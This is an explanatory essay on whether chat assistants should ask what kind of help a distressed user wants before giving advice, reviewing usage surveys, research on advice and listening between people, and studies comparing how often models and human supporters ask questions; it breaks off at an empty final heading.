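# Clarifying questions before advice in emotional conversations with chat assistants

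## What an assistant can ask before it gives advice

People use chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for work and to look things up, but also to talk about bereavement, quarrels and worry. Many of these personal messages describe a problem without asking for anything, so the assistant doesn't know whether the writer wants a plan, facts, or someone to listen. It can guess, or it can ask first. Few studies directly compare guessing with asking, and most of the evidence is about related topics, such as how people react to follow-up questions in general.

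Take an invented user who writes: "My mother died three weeks ago and my brother won't speak to me." The message stops there.

An assistant might suggest steps: "I'm so sorry. You could send your brother a short note that doesn't ask for a reply, find a relative you both trust to talk to him, and look for a bereavement group near you." It might offer sympathy without advice: "I'm so sorry. Three weeks is very recent, and having your brother go silent on top of it sounds terribly lonely." Or it might ask what the user wants: "I'm so sorry. Would you like to think about what to do about your brother, or would you rather just talk about how things have been?"

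The assistant can't tell from the message which reply is best. The list of steps won't help much if the user has already sent the note twice. If the user has to agree a funeral bill with the brother by Friday, the sympathetic reply may seem kind but useless. Asking avoids both mistakes, but soon after a death even a small choice can feel like work, and the user has opened up and received a question in return. So an assistant can ask too little or too much. Under-asking means answering on a guess when a question would have served the user better. Over-questioning means asking when the need is already clear, or asking so much that it burdens the user.

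### Solutions, listening and information

Solutions propose an action, such as writing a note to a brother. Listening means acknowledging and exploring what the user feels without proposing action. Information means facts without a recommendation, such as whether poor sleep is common after a death or who inherits when there is no will.

*Support vs Advice & Holding Off Solutions*, a forum essay about everyday conversation, distinguishes talk in which a person wants empathy from talk in which they want suggestions. According to the essay, people confuse the two because both start with someone describing something that bothers them. If that is right, an opening message is often poor evidence of what its writer wants.

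Some messages make clear whether the user wants advice. Leiden University's *AI as a listening ear* quotes a typical one, "I'm having issues with my partner, what should I do?", and asking that person whether they want advice would be unnecessary. The bereaved user's message is closer to what OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) labels "expressing", where a user shares views or feelings and seeks neither information nor action. But this label only describes the message, and people can want advice without asking for it.

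Users can also want several things. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,641 people in seven countries and asked the 1,343 who used chatbots for emotional support what they used them for. The most common purpose was managing stress and anxiety (49.4%), followed by encouragement or motivation (42.5%), processing emotions (41.3%), relationship support (30.2%) and company to ease loneliness (17.6%). These shares add up to 181%, so the average user named nearly two of the five purposes. The purposes may have come up on different days, but a single conversation can also include more than one. The bereaved user might well want to cry about their mother first and then draft a message to their brother.

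Users also don't always know whether they need advice or listening. According to the forum essay, people often discover after talking for a while that their problem is different from the one they first described. For example, the brother's silence might stem from an argument at the hospital that the user has not yet mentioned. A user who had to choose between advice and listening in the first minute would be choosing before they had identified the problem.

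It is harder to tell whether what people want changes during a conversation with a chatbot. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who reworded their prompts, reloaded replies and steered the chatbot until its answers matched their expectations. These people may have changed their minds, or they could equally have wanted the same thing throughout and got a bad first reply. In either case, the assistant does better to phrase its question so that "both" and "I don't know" are easy answers, and to treat the user's answer as provisional.

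### Four kinds of question

An assistant can ask a kind-of-help question to find out whether the user wants solutions, listening or information, such as "Would you like to think about what to do, or would you rather just talk?" This is one type of clarifying question, which an assistant uses to settle what the user meant or needs before it answers. Other clarifying questions serve different purposes. If the user had written "he's taken the house keys", the assistant could ask whether "he" is the brother, but the answer wouldn't show what help the user wants. A shopping assistant might ask for a shoe size, which the customer knows and loses nothing by giving, whereas a grieving person may have no ready answer to a kind-of-help question and may find it painful to look for one. Good results for clarifying questions in shopping are therefore weak evidence for asking the bereaved user to choose.

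A follow-up question, such as "What was your mother like?", invites the user to say more about something already understood. Such questions are often part of listening, but a supporter could ask ten in a row and never learn whether the other person wanted advice. A researcher who only counts questions can therefore give a high score to an assistant that never asks what kind of help the user wants. Follow-up questions can also confuse someone who wants advice, which asking what kind of help they want might prevent. The forum essay recommends asking curious questions about the problem and holding back solutions, but it reports that when the other person wanted advice, they took the questions for veiled proposals and could not see what they were supposed to do.

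In a permission question, the assistant asks if it may give advice: "Can I suggest something about your brother?" Unlike a question about what kind of help the user wants, it offers only advice, so a "no" leaves open whether the user wants to talk, wants facts, or wants to stop. A "yes" may be politeness, since the question implies that the advice is ready. CNA's *AI can be more comforting than a person*, by the psychologists Sarah Walker and Belen Lopez-Perez, recommends that people ask whether someone upset wants advice before offering any, partly because too many suggestions can leave a person feeling less heard. Their experiments compared finished messages written by people and by language models. The recommendation is a reasonable inference from such research, but comparing finished messages cannot show how a distressed person reacts to being asked.

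A risk question checks whether the user is in danger, such as "Are you having any thoughts of ending your life?" The user's preference is a poor guide to whether the assistant should ask it. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health concerns who had used AI for emotional support. The more acute a participant's condition was, the less they favoured crisis escalation, in which a chatbot steers the user towards emergency help. Escalation goes further than a question, so the result does not show that people at risk dislike being asked. It does show why a developer cannot judge risk questions by user satisfaction alone, as it might judge an offer to listen.

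Such cases are a small share of use, but the stakes are high. Varadarajan and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. They also cite earlier work in which models responded appropriately to suicide-related questions at very low and very high levels of risk but departed from expert judgement at intermediate levels. One more question from the assistant could do the most good at those intermediate levels. The bereaved user may be at one of them, because a recent death and a broken family tie give some cause for concern but the message contains no sign of suicidal thoughts.

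Each of these questions has its own test of success, so evidence that one works doesn't show that another does. A question about what kind of help the person wants works if the next reply fits their need better than a guess would have. A follow-up question works if the person says more and feels heard. A permission question works if it makes advice easier to take or refuse, and a risk question works if it reveals danger the assistant would otherwise have missed. Even if researchers showed that people like partners who ask many follow-up questions, the bereaved user might enjoy being asked about their mother and still resent having to choose between "advice" and "listening", as if filling in a form.

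### How many people use chatbots for emotional support

Estimates of how many adults use chatbots for emotional support range from one in ten to well over half, and much of the difference comes from how surveys word the question. Pew Research Center (2026) polled 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and asked those who use chatbots whether they ever do so "for emotional support or advice". One in five said yes, which is 10% of all adults because about half use no chatbot. In a separate item, 8% of chatbot users, or 4% of all adults, said they use chatbots for companionship. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that the rate in that age group is double the rate for all adults.

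Surveys that define emotional use more broadly report higher figures. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) includes companionship and social interaction as well as support in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its survey of 2,028 people, designed to match the UK census, found that 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, 8% weekly and 4% daily. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) classes 27% of US adult internet users as "AI companion users", a group that can include people who use a language model only for amusement. YouGov interviewed 4,268 people in May 2026 to identify this group, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*. Half of the group agreed that they use AI to "talk through personal problems or feelings". They make up between 13% and 14% of internet-using adults,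 fairly close to Pew's 10%.

The seven-country survey is harder to reconcile with the rest. In November 2025, Amat-Lefort and colleagues told participants that emotional support included managing stress, processing emotions and personal reflection, and 28.9% reported using chatbots for it. The share was about 20% in France and the Netherlands, 31.5% in the United States and 59% in the United Kingdom. The American figure is three times Pew's, and the British figure is far above AISI's. The participants came from a commercial panel, and a single yes-or-no question identified users, so the 28.9% is probably a better estimate for the panel than for any country.

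In November 2025, 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had turned to a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier, according to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026). The report uses a nationally representative sample of 1,009. About 63% of these users had told nobody about it, so often no parent or friend could notice when a chatbot misjudged what they needed. HealthDay's *One-Third Of Young Adults Have Used AI Chatbots For Mental Health Help* (2026) covers a paper published on 30 November 2026, which found that 34% of 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24 had used a chatbot for mental health support at least once, and 27% had in the previous month.

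Developers' logs produce different figures from surveys because they count messages or conversations rather than people. *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, from the United Nations University (UNU), reports that relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of ChatGPT messages. The two kinds of figure are compatible, since someone who sends a hundred messages about spreadsheets and two about their mother counts as an emotional user in a survey but adds only two emotional messages to a log.

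None of these sources shows how often people write as the bereaved user does. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that about 6% of sampled conversations from March and April 2026 sought personal guidance. Its definition requires the user to ask what they should do, as in "Should I…?", so a message that asks for nothing would not count. The "Expressing" category, which OpenAI has put at 11% of ChatGPT use, would include that message but also covers exploration and play. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025 and found that 31% of those who use chatbots at least weekly do so for "personal and emotional support" occasionally or very often. Their examples included both talking through relationship problems and asking for help with important decisions, so the figure doesn't separate people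 who want listening from people who want solutions.

### Preference training

Much of an assistant's manner, including whether it tends to answer or to ask, comes from preference training. A developer has a language model write two or more replies to the same message, and raters, who may be people or other AI models, mark the one they prefer. In a common version of the method, the developer uses thousands of these comparisons to train a separate scoring model to predict which replies raters will like, then adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring replies more probable. The assistant can learn a habit such as offering three steps or asking first from these choices, without anyone writing a rule for it. Anthropic describes one exercise of this general type for relationship advice, in which Claude wrote two replies to each invented scenario and a separate copy of Claude graded them against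 the company's written principles. For the message about the mother and the brother, raters might see the list of steps next to the question about what kind of help the user wants. If they give a single-turn rating, which means judging a reply without seeing the conversation it leads to, they compare finished advice with a question that the user has not yet had a chance to answer.

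## Research on advice and listening between people

Researchers studied the choice between advising and listening for decades before designers of chat assistants faced it. They recorded phone calls, collected diaries, ran laboratory experiments and wrote counselling manuals. Much of this work favours some listening before advice, but far less of it concerns asking people which they want.

### Troubles-telling and advice in the form of questions

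Conversation analysts record natural talk, transcribe it in detail and examine how each turn shapes the next. Jefferson and Lee (1981), in *The rejection of advice*, observed that people talking about their troubles repeatedly turned down advice, and suggested that two similar kinds of conversation were getting mixed up. In a "troubles-telling", one person describes a difficulty and the other attends to that person and their experience. In a "service encounter", such as a call to a plumber, both attend to the problem and how to fix it. A listener who responds to a troubles-telling with advice starts a service encounter that the teller may not have wanted.

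On this account, people can reject sound advice. Suppose the assistant suggests a short note to the brother and the bereaved user replies, "I've already written to him." If the assistant then proposes a phone call, it has treated the reply as a comment on the note, when the user may have been resisting the move to solutions. Jefferson and Lee offer this only as a possible explanation, and transcripts can't show whether the teller would have felt better without the advice. The account may also fit chat assistants less well than it fits friends, because an assistant is a service and some users will have opened it wanting a service encounter.

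Counsellors often phrase advice as a question. Butler, Potter and colleagues (2010), in *Advice-implicative interrogatives*, studied Kids Helpline, an Australian counselling service for children and young people, and found counsellors asking whether a course of action would be relevant or workable. An invented example is "Is there a teacher you could talk to about this?" The counsellor has suggested talking to a teacher and implied that it would be sensible. But the child knows the teachers and the counsellor doesn't, so the child can say "they'd just ring my mum" without seeming to reject the counsellor's advice. Butler and colleagues argue that the question form softens the way advice tells people what they ought to do and implies that the adviser knows better.

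People who aren't professionals also use questions to give advice. Shaw, Potter and Hepburn (2015), in *Advice-implicative actions*, found mothers doing this when advising their young-adult daughters in a collection of 51 phone calls.

In everyday talk, a curious question often contains a hidden proposal, which is another reason not to judge an assistant by how many questions it asks. "Have you thought about writing to your brother?" looks like a follow-up question, but an assistant that asks it has already guessed that the user wants a solution and picked one. *Support vs Advice & Holding Off Solutions* reports that people who want advice can hear a hidden proposal in a curious question, and their experience of everyday talk may explain why.

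### Matching support to the need

In 1990 Cutrona proposed an "optimal matching" model, in which people should get the kind of support their situation calls for. She and Daniel Russell developed it in a chapter the same year. They distinguished emotional support, esteem support (reassurance about a person's worth), network support (a sense of belonging), tangible help and information. They also classified stressful events, partly by how much control people have over them. Under this model, advice and information should help most when someone can change the situation, and comfort should help most when they can't. The National Cancer Institute's *Social Support* gives a strict version of the hypothesis, in which support improves coping only to the extent that its type fits the demands of the stress.

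The bereaved user's message contains both kinds of stress. Nobody can undo the mother's death, but the user may be able to do something about the brother's silence. Matching support to the situation would therefore mean offering comfort about the death and perhaps advice about the silence, but it doesn't show which the user wants to talk about tonight.

Shu, Bolger and Ochsner (2021), in *Social Emotion Regulation Strategies Are Differentially Helpful for Anxiety and Sadness*, tested whether the kind of help that suits people depends on the emotion they feel. They reasoned that advice should suit anxiety better, because anxiety signals a threat that a person might still avoid, and that emotional support should suit sadness better, because sadness signals a loss that has already happened. They asked 100 people to describe a current event that made them anxious and one that made them sad, and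 to rate how helpful advice and emotional support would be for each on a nine-point scale. For the sad events, people expected more help from emotional support (7.11) than from advice (6.43). For the anxious events, they expected about the same from both (6.93 and 7.05).

Shu and colleagues then showed a selection of these descriptions to 88 other people. For anxiety, these would-be helpers rated advice more than a point above emotional support, while the anxious people themselves reported hardly any difference. For sadness, the helpers rated emotional support 1.31 points above advice, about twice the gap that the sad people reported. The helpers were broadly right about which kind of support people preferred, but they overestimated how strong the preference was. An assistant that chose its reply by detecting anxiety or sadness could make the same mistake, which is one of the better arguments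 for checking with the person.

The evidence is weaker when people receive actual replies. In a second study, Shu and colleagues recruited people who were anxious about money or sad about losing a close relationship. They trained helpers to write either about ways to change the situation or about other ways to see it, which psychologists call reappraisal. The 131 recipients who completed the study rated the replies on a seven-point scale. Anxious recipients rated replies about changing the situation higher than reappraisal (5.07 versus 4.39), while sad recipients rated reappraisal higher (5.33 versus 4.65). This matches the prediction, but the pattern was statistically significant only after Shu and colleagues adjusted for recipients' personality traits, and no individual comparison was significant after correction. The pattern was similar a month later. Reappraisal also differs from listening,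 because it tries to change how the person thinks.

That difference matters in an experiment whose results went against matching. Batenburg and Das (2014), in *An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events*, had 115 people, mostly students, spend 15 minutes writing about the most stressful event in their lives at the time. Half wrote about their deepest emotions, and half wrote about what they had learned and how they might see the event more positively. Each then received either no reply or a comforting or reappraising reply, supposedly from another participant. Batenburg and Das expected comfort to work best for those who had written about their emotions.

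Among those people, however, negative emotion averaged 1.64 on a five-point scale after the reappraising reply, 2.35 after the comforting one and 2.19 after silence. The comforting reply was statistically no better than silence. Yet participants judged the reappraising and comforting replies equally appropriate, pleasant and supportive, and their judgements were unrelated to how they felt afterwards. If this holds more widely, a person's approval of a supportive message is a poor measure of whether it relieved their distress, which is a problem for anyone who trains or evaluates assistants on such approval.

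This is only limited evidence against listening, though. Batenburg and Das used a single prewritten message for each kind of support, so the comforting reply could not mention details from what the person had written, as a good listener would. It thanked them for their story, said that it must have been intense, and claimed a similar experience. The reappraising reply was just as generic, but it praised how the writer had handled things, and people may enjoy praise even from a stranger who doesn't know the details. Batenburg and Das also report that some studies of matching found the predicted effects and others did not.

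People seem to match support to need in daily life, often without asking. Dunkel Schetter and Folkman (1987) found that the support people received was linked more strongly to how they coped than to their personality or their view of the stressful situation. They argued that coping behaviour gives others cues about what a person wants. Something similar happens in writing. *Eliciting and Receiving Online Support* analysed 1,000 coded messages from online support groups and found that the more negative feeling people disclosed in an opening post, the more emotional support they got in the first reply. Disclosing feelings had no significant link with the amount of information they got.

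So readers can take cues from text, as an assistant can. Neither finding shows that the reader correctly guessed what people wanted, because the researchers measured what people received, which may be different.

### Feng's sequence: support, inquiry, advice

In *When Should Advice Be Given?*, Feng (2014) tested a model in which the helper first offers emotional support, then asks about and analyses the problem, and only then gives advice. A helper can follow this order without knowing beforehand what the person needs. Emotional support eases the person's distress and makes the conversation feel safe. Asking about the problem lets the helper judge whether the person wants advice and avoid suggesting something they have already tried.

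Feng recruited 572 students in the United States and 540 in China. Each read a transcript of a conversation about either failing an important exam or wanting a raise in an underpaid part-time job, and imagined having that conversation with a real friend. Feng wrote eleven versions for each problem, covering every order of the three steps, every pairing of advice with one of the other steps, and advice alone. Participants rated the quality of the advice and their intention to follow it on seven-point scales.

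| When the friend gave the advice | Quality of advice | Intention to follow it |
|---|---:|---:|
| After emotional support | 5.74 | 5.31 |
| Before emotional support | 5.49 | 4.93 |
| Without emotional support | 5.15 | 4.81 |
| After inquiry | 5.76 | 5.28 |
| Before inquiry | 5.15 | 4.96 |
| Without inquiry | 5.21 | 4.82 |
| After support, then inquiry (Feng's sequence) | 5.68 | 6.11 |
| After inquiry, then support | 5.14 | 5.64 |

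Advice scored roughly half a point higher on most comparisons when either step came before it. Inquiry after the advice did not improve its perceived quality. An assistant that lists suggestions and then asks how the user sees the problem would be using the less successful order.

The effects are small. Emotional support explained about 5% of the variation in quality ratings and 3% in intentions, and inquiry explained about 4% and 2%. Feng calls the advantage of the full sequence "relatively small".

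The figures are also better evidence for offering emotional support or inquiring before giving advice than for always doing both. The full sequence scored slightly lower on quality than the average for all versions in which advice followed emotional support or followed inquiry. It was clearly ahead only on intention to follow the advice.

In Feng's model, the two main reasons to inquire are to learn whether advice is welcome and to fit it to the person. The experiment could not test either benefit, because the friend gave the same advice in all eleven versions. It measured how much better that advice seemed when the friend had first shown an interest in the problem. Unlike the bereaved user, the person in the transcript had also said that they didn't know what to do, which amounts to asking for advice. Feng expected preparation to matter more for unsolicited advice and for more serious troubles,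 but did not test either.

Feng reports that the Americans rated advice with emotional support or inquiry more highly than the Chinese participants did. But the Americans also rated the advice more highly overall, by about the same margin, and the benefit of each step did not differ significantly between the two countries. The results therefore give little reason to use a different order in each country.

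Other tests had mostly similar results. Feng's earlier dissertation, *Features and effects of advice in supportive interactions in two cultures*, found an advantage for the full sequence among 431 American and 220 Chinese students. But a test Feng published in 2009 found no gain from inquiry, so the evidence for that step is less consistent than the evidence for emotional support.

In *The Influence of Emotional Support Quality on Advice Evaluation and Outcomes* (2017), 228 people discussed a current problem with a friend and then assessed the advice they got. The quality of the friend's emotional support affected how people received the advice, partly because good support made the advice seem more polite. Talking with a friend is closer to real life than reading a transcript, but the researchers didn't assign friends to be supportive, so those who gave better support may also have given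 better advice.

### What counsellors do before they advise

Counsellors are trained to delay advice for longer than Feng's friend did. Clara Hill's textbook *Helping Skills* divides the work into three stages. During exploration, the helper listens, restates what the client has said, reflects feelings and asks open questions. During insight, the helper and client try to understand why the client thinks, feels or acts in a certain way. They work on what to change only in the action stage, which is where direct guidance belongs. Researchers later adapted the stages to build a corpus of human support chats for testing language models.

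For the bereaved user, exploration might bring out the argument at the hospital, and insight the user's guilt about it. The note to the brother would then need to be quite different from the one the assistant first had in mind. But a counselling client has agreed to talk for perhaps an hour, possibly one of many, while a chat user may leave after two replies. An assistant that saves its help for the third stage might therefore never give any.

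Motivational interviewing deals more directly with the urge to give advice. William Miller first described this counselling style for people with drinking problems and developed it with Stephen Rollnick. They warn against the "righting reflex", a helper's urge to fix what seems wrong with someone's life. If a counsellor argues for change with a client who is in two minds, the client tends to supply the arguments against it and may come away more attached to them. The user who half wants to contact their brother could answer a list of reasons to do so by explaining why it would never work.

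The method still allows advice, but counsellors ask permission first, as in "Would it be all right if I told you what has helped other people?" They then offer the information or suggestion and ask what the client makes of it. The last question gives a client who agreed only out of politeness a chance to object. A coding manual that trainers use to assess recorded sessions separates persuasion with permission from persuasion without it.

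The same manual sets a benchmark for the ratio of reflections to questions. A reflection restates what the client said or seems to mean, such as "You miss her, and you're also angry that he's left you to deal with it alone." Under the manual, one reflection per question is fair and two is good. Its developers based these thresholds on expert opinion and meant them for sessions about changing behaviour, so they aren't a target for a chat with a grieving person. But they do show that experienced practitioners regard a long run of questions as poor listening.

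A reflection can also help show what kind of help the user wants without making them choose from a list of options. If the assistant writes, "It sounds as though your brother's silence is hurting as much as anything right now," the user can agree, correct it or ask what to do about it. But a wrong reflection can sound presumptuous, and someone who wants practical help may wait several turns for it.

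### When people do better with support they don't notice

All of these approaches assume that a distressed person benefits when support is offered openly. However, Gable and Gosnell (2012) note that believing support is available is associated with good outcomes, while receiving it is associated with them only weakly, not at all, or even negatively.

Niall Bolger and colleagues found a possible reason in the diaries of couples in which one partner was preparing for the New York bar examination. They compared the support one partner reported giving with the support the other reported receiving. According to Maisel and Gable (2009), support that only the provider reported was associated with less depression and anxiety than support the recipient noticed. Such unnoticed support might include cooking dinner or taking a phone call without drawing attention to it.

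A diary study can't rule out that people get more visible support on their worst days. Experiments can deal with this by assigning support at random. Shrout (2009) describes three in which participants had to give an impromptu speech that others would evaluate. In two, a confederate posing as a fellow student gave practical advice on preparing the speech, either openly or in a way that participants would not take as help. In the third, the support was emotional, given as direct or indirect reassurance. Across the three, people who received visible support became more distressed than those who got no advice or didn't recognise the support they got.

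A likely explanation is that open help implies the person needs it. Feng similarly argues that advice can suggest the recipient lacks knowledge or competence. By the same reasoning, asking "Do you want advice, or do you want me to listen?" could make things slightly worse for some people, because they learn that the other person sees them as needing support.

I would not push the finding too far.

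Maisel and Gable report that the effect varies a good deal, and propose that it depends on whether the recipient feels understood, validated and cared for. The stress of giving a speech in a laboratory is also a poor proxy for grief over a death in the family. The participants had not asked for support, whereas a person who writes to an assistant about their mother has at least started the conversation. Shu and colleagues recruited only people who wanted support, because earlier work had suggested that visible support helps mainly when people want it. If that is right, asking could help by establishing whether someone wants support.

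A newly bereaved person may also not know how to answer "What do you need?" People who have supported the bereaved often recommend making a specific offer instead, such as bringing dinner on Tuesday, which the person only has to accept or decline. This advice comes from experience rather than experiments, but it suggests how an assistant might word its question. "I can help you think about what to say to your brother, or you can tell me about your mum" takes less effort to answer than "What kind of support are you looking for?"

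### Asking "do you want advice or listening?"

None of the experiments described here compared people who were asked "advice or listening?" with people whose helper guessed. In Feng's experiment, the friend asked about the problem but not about the kind of help the person wanted. Shu and colleagues asked people how useful each kind of support would be, but assigned the replies without regard to their answers. Batenburg and Das chose the reply at random.

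Popular guidance, such as Walker and Lopez-Perez's, recommends asking first anyway, and it may well be sound. *Understanding advice in supportive interactions* (2004) identifies receptiveness as one of the most consistent influences on how people judge advice and how it affects them, so a helper has good reason to find out how receptive someone is. But a helper might learn that just as well by listening for a few minutes. The person's answer to a direct question might also be wrong, since Batenburg and Das's participants rated comfort as highly as the reply that actually lowered their distress.

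A direct test of asking first would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could recruit people with a current problem and randomly assign some to a helper who asks which kind of help they want and then provides it. Others would get immediate advice, immediate listening, or a helper who infers which kind they want from what they say. The last group is essential because without it, a good result for asking might only show that replies work better when they fit what the person wants. The researchers would need to measure distress after the reply and satisfaction with it, and record how many people answered "both" or "I don't know".

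## How often models ask, compared with human supporters

Researchers can compare how many questions models and people ask in the same conversation. Chat assistants from 2023 and 2024 mostly asked fewer questions than people did and gave more advice. In a counselling test from August 2026, three newer models asked more questions than human therapists did. These counts rarely separate questions about the kind of help someone wants from other questions.

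### Therapists and chatbots on the same script

In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (2025), Scholich, Barr and colleagues gave 17 licensed therapists and several popular chatbots the same messages from two invented clients. One client was caught between his girlfriend and his family. The other described depression and social anxiety, and later suicidal thoughts. Each script had five or six messages, and the therapists typed a reply to each before seeing the next. Two raters then labelled each reply using a standard list of therapeutic techniques.

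| Average for each therapist or chatbot | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---:|---:|
| Requests for elaboration | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Suggestions | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Teaching about psychology or therapy | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Affirmation | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Reassurance | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Words written | 393 | 1,415 |

Every difference in the table was statistically significant. Most of the requests for elaboration were probably follow-up questions, because such a request asks for more about something specific in the client's problem.

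The chatbots wrote 3.6 times as much as the therapists, which inflates their count of suggestions. They made a suggestion about every 190 words, compared with about every 130 for therapists. But they asked for elaboration only about every 415 words, compared with about every 60 for therapists. The finding that chatbots ask fewer questions is therefore firmer than the finding that they give more advice, although a distressed reader still has to read all seven suggestions.

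The therapists also commented on some of the chatbots' replies. One complained that Pi, a companion chatbot, was advising the first client without knowing whether he had met his girlfriend last week or three years ago. Another liked some of the suggestions from Replika, also a companion chatbot, but wanted them phrased as questions, such as whether the client had considered telling his family what made his girlfriend a good match. A question like that is still advice, much like the questions counsellors asked on Kids Helpline.

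In the second script, what the therapists found most lacking in the chatbots' replies was questions about risk. The therapists would have asked about a plan, the means to carry it out and any earlier attempts. Some chatbots offered reassurance instead, and only three of the seven that Scholich and colleagues tested gave the client a specific number to call.

Those seven chatbots included GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Sonnet, all in their 1 May 2024 versions. The therapists saw transcripts from only three: ChatGPT, Pi and Replika. Scholich and colleagues don't clearly state how many chatbots the averages cover, but their test statistics are consistent with seven and would be impossible with three. Developers have since replaced these models several times, so the figures describe early chat assistants.

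The client's messages were scripted in advance, so a therapist who asked how long the couple had been together never got an answer. Scholich and colleagues could therefore show that therapists ask more questions, but not that the answers led to better help. Most of the therapists also believed that therapy is about asking questions rather than giving advice, which may not be what someone using a chat assistant wants.

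### Models in the supporter's place

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) used real conversations instead of scripts. It drew 100 chats from Emotional Support Conversations (ESConv), a corpus of 1,053 typed conversations between crowd workers. In each chat, one worker described a problem and the other, who had taken a tutorial on the stages and techniques of emotional support, tried to help.

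Shaikh and colleagues had a model write a message at each point in a real conversation where the human supporter had written one. They told the model to play a therapist and gave it the conversation up to that point, with the supporter's earlier messages rather than its own, so the model and the supporter always responded to the same history. GPT-4 then labelled each message by its main function.

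Follow-up questions made up 27.9% of the human supporters' turns and 10.8% of GPT-3.5's turns. GPT-3.5 was a model used in ChatGPT at the time. Clarifying questions made up 3.1% of the human supporters' turns and none of GPT-3.5's.

Shaikh and colleagues repeated the comparison in online English lessons, where GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 11.6% of turns and human teachers in 12.0%. The model's rate was about the same in the support chats, so the gap there arose because human supporters asked far more often than the teachers did.

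The human supporters seldom asked clarifying questions either. Shaikh and colleagues cut each chat to 22 messages, or about eleven supporter turns, so a supporter asked one roughly every three chats. The supporters had taken a tutorial and were discussing a stranger's problem, yet they mostly worked out what the stranger meant without checking. An assistant that didn't check what the bereaved user meant would be behaving much like them.

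Shaikh and colleagues also defined clarifying questions narrowly, counting only attempts to clear up something the other person had already said, as in "Did you mean your brother?" They mention a rule of thumb that a question that sounds awkward after "O.K." is probably a clarification. "O.K. Would you like to think about what to do, or would you rather just talk?" sounds natural, so any question about what kind of help someone wanted would probably have counted as a follow-up question.

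Some models asked follow-up questions more often. GPT-3.5-instruct, which OpenAI trained by an older procedure, asked them in 29% of turns, slightly more than people did, and GPT-4 asked them in 12%. In training experiments, Shaikh and colleagues linked the shortfall to preference training.

Shaikh and colleagues also checked whether models asked follow-up questions in the same places as people, using a scale on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. GPT-3.5 scored 0.12. GPT-3.5-instruct scored 0.22, even though it asked as often as the human supporters, so a model could match the human rate while asking at moments that few people would choose. People don't agree closely either, and there is no single correct turn at which to ask. When pairs of self-described therapists and counsellors independently continued the same 50 chats, they scored 0.36. Telling GPT-3.5 to ask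 more made it ask more often, but improved the placement of its questions much less.

A later benchmark casts doubt on whether these crowd workers are a good standard. For *HEART* (2026), 12 people and 16 language models wrote new replies for 300 conversations, most of them from ESConv, and AI judges compared the replies in pairs. The corpus's original replies won only 11.2% of their comparisons, less than any of the models and far less than the best of the new human writers, who won 53%. It is therefore not obvious that an assistant should aim to ask questions as often as the original supporters did.

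Human raters also compared the new replies in single-turn ratings. They preferred the model's reply in 46.8% of cases and the person's in 35.8%, and rated the rest as ties. Some of the benchmark's authors work for Hippocratic AI, whose own model came second in the ranking.

*HEART* also sorted the replies into 15 strategies, including asking clarifying questions. People spread their replies more evenly across the strategies, while models relied heavily on reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement. The models included GPT-5, so the difference in style persisted after GPT-3.5. This doesn't show that the newer models asked fewer clarifying questions than people, because a supporter can rely on a few strategies and still ask many questions.

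### Chatbots that ask and therapists who advise

In *Chatbots’ Empathetic Conversations and Responses*, Chin, Baek and colleagues (2025) analysed 6,850 exchanges about low mood between users and SimSimi, a chatbot for casual conversation, from 2016 to 2021. Among the replies they judged relevant, open questions such as "Why are you sad?" (21.8%) were more common than solutions (7.1%) or clarifying questions (2.0%). The raters had excluded almost half of SimSimi's replies as irrelevant, so open questions made up only about 11% of all its replies.

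SimSimi retrieves its replies from a database instead of composing them. Users taught it those replies, often because they wanted to hear them. Its questions therefore partly reflect what ordinary people think a chatbot should say to someone who is sad, so it is an unusual human baseline.

Chin and colleagues then sent 15 typical messages to seven other products, three times each. ChatGPT offered solutions in 95.2% of its relevant replies, usually after a line of sympathy and often in more than 250 words. Only three of the 15 messages were from the category of people seeking ways to deal with depression. Among SimSimi's real users, such requests made up just 4.1% of the messages about low mood. If the other users mainly wanted to be heard, solutions were the wrong response to most messages, but Chin and colleagues had no way to ask them.

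Woebot, a mental health app, replied with a clarifying question 97.3% of the time, typically by naming a problem such as loneliness and asking whether it had understood correctly. The app needed the answer to choose what to offer next. A high rate of clarifying questions can therefore come from a product's design, and doesn't necessarily mean that the product is good at detecting when a question is useful.

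Human therapists can also be quite directive. In *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, Lamm, Herbener and colleagues (2026) asked 54 clinicians to rate replies to five invented patients in an internet-based course of cognitive behavioural therapy. The patients had functional somatic disorder, a condition with persistent physical symptoms that other diagnoses don't explain better. Therapists wrote half the replies and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B wrote the other half, but the clinicians didn't know which were which.

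They rated the two sets almost equally for overall quality, at 4.00 out of 5 for the model and 3.96 for the therapists. Thirty clinicians added comments that showed more of a difference. They often praised the therapists' replies for balancing empathy with direction and challenge, and for suggesting concrete changes. They found the model's replies well written and often good at inviting reflection, but also generic, sometimes too empathetic and not challenging enough.

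This appears to contradict the therapists in Scholich and colleagues' study, who complained that chatbots were too directive. The settings explain much of the difference. A patient in a structured course has already agreed to work on particular problems, and the therapist knows the programme. Scholich's therapists were meeting a client for the first time and knew almost nothing about what he wanted. Lamm and colleagues did not count questions, so their results can't show whether the therapists asked fewer than the model. But the results suggest that clinicians welcome direct advice once the purpose of the conversation is clear.

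### Newer models with instructions to act as counsellors

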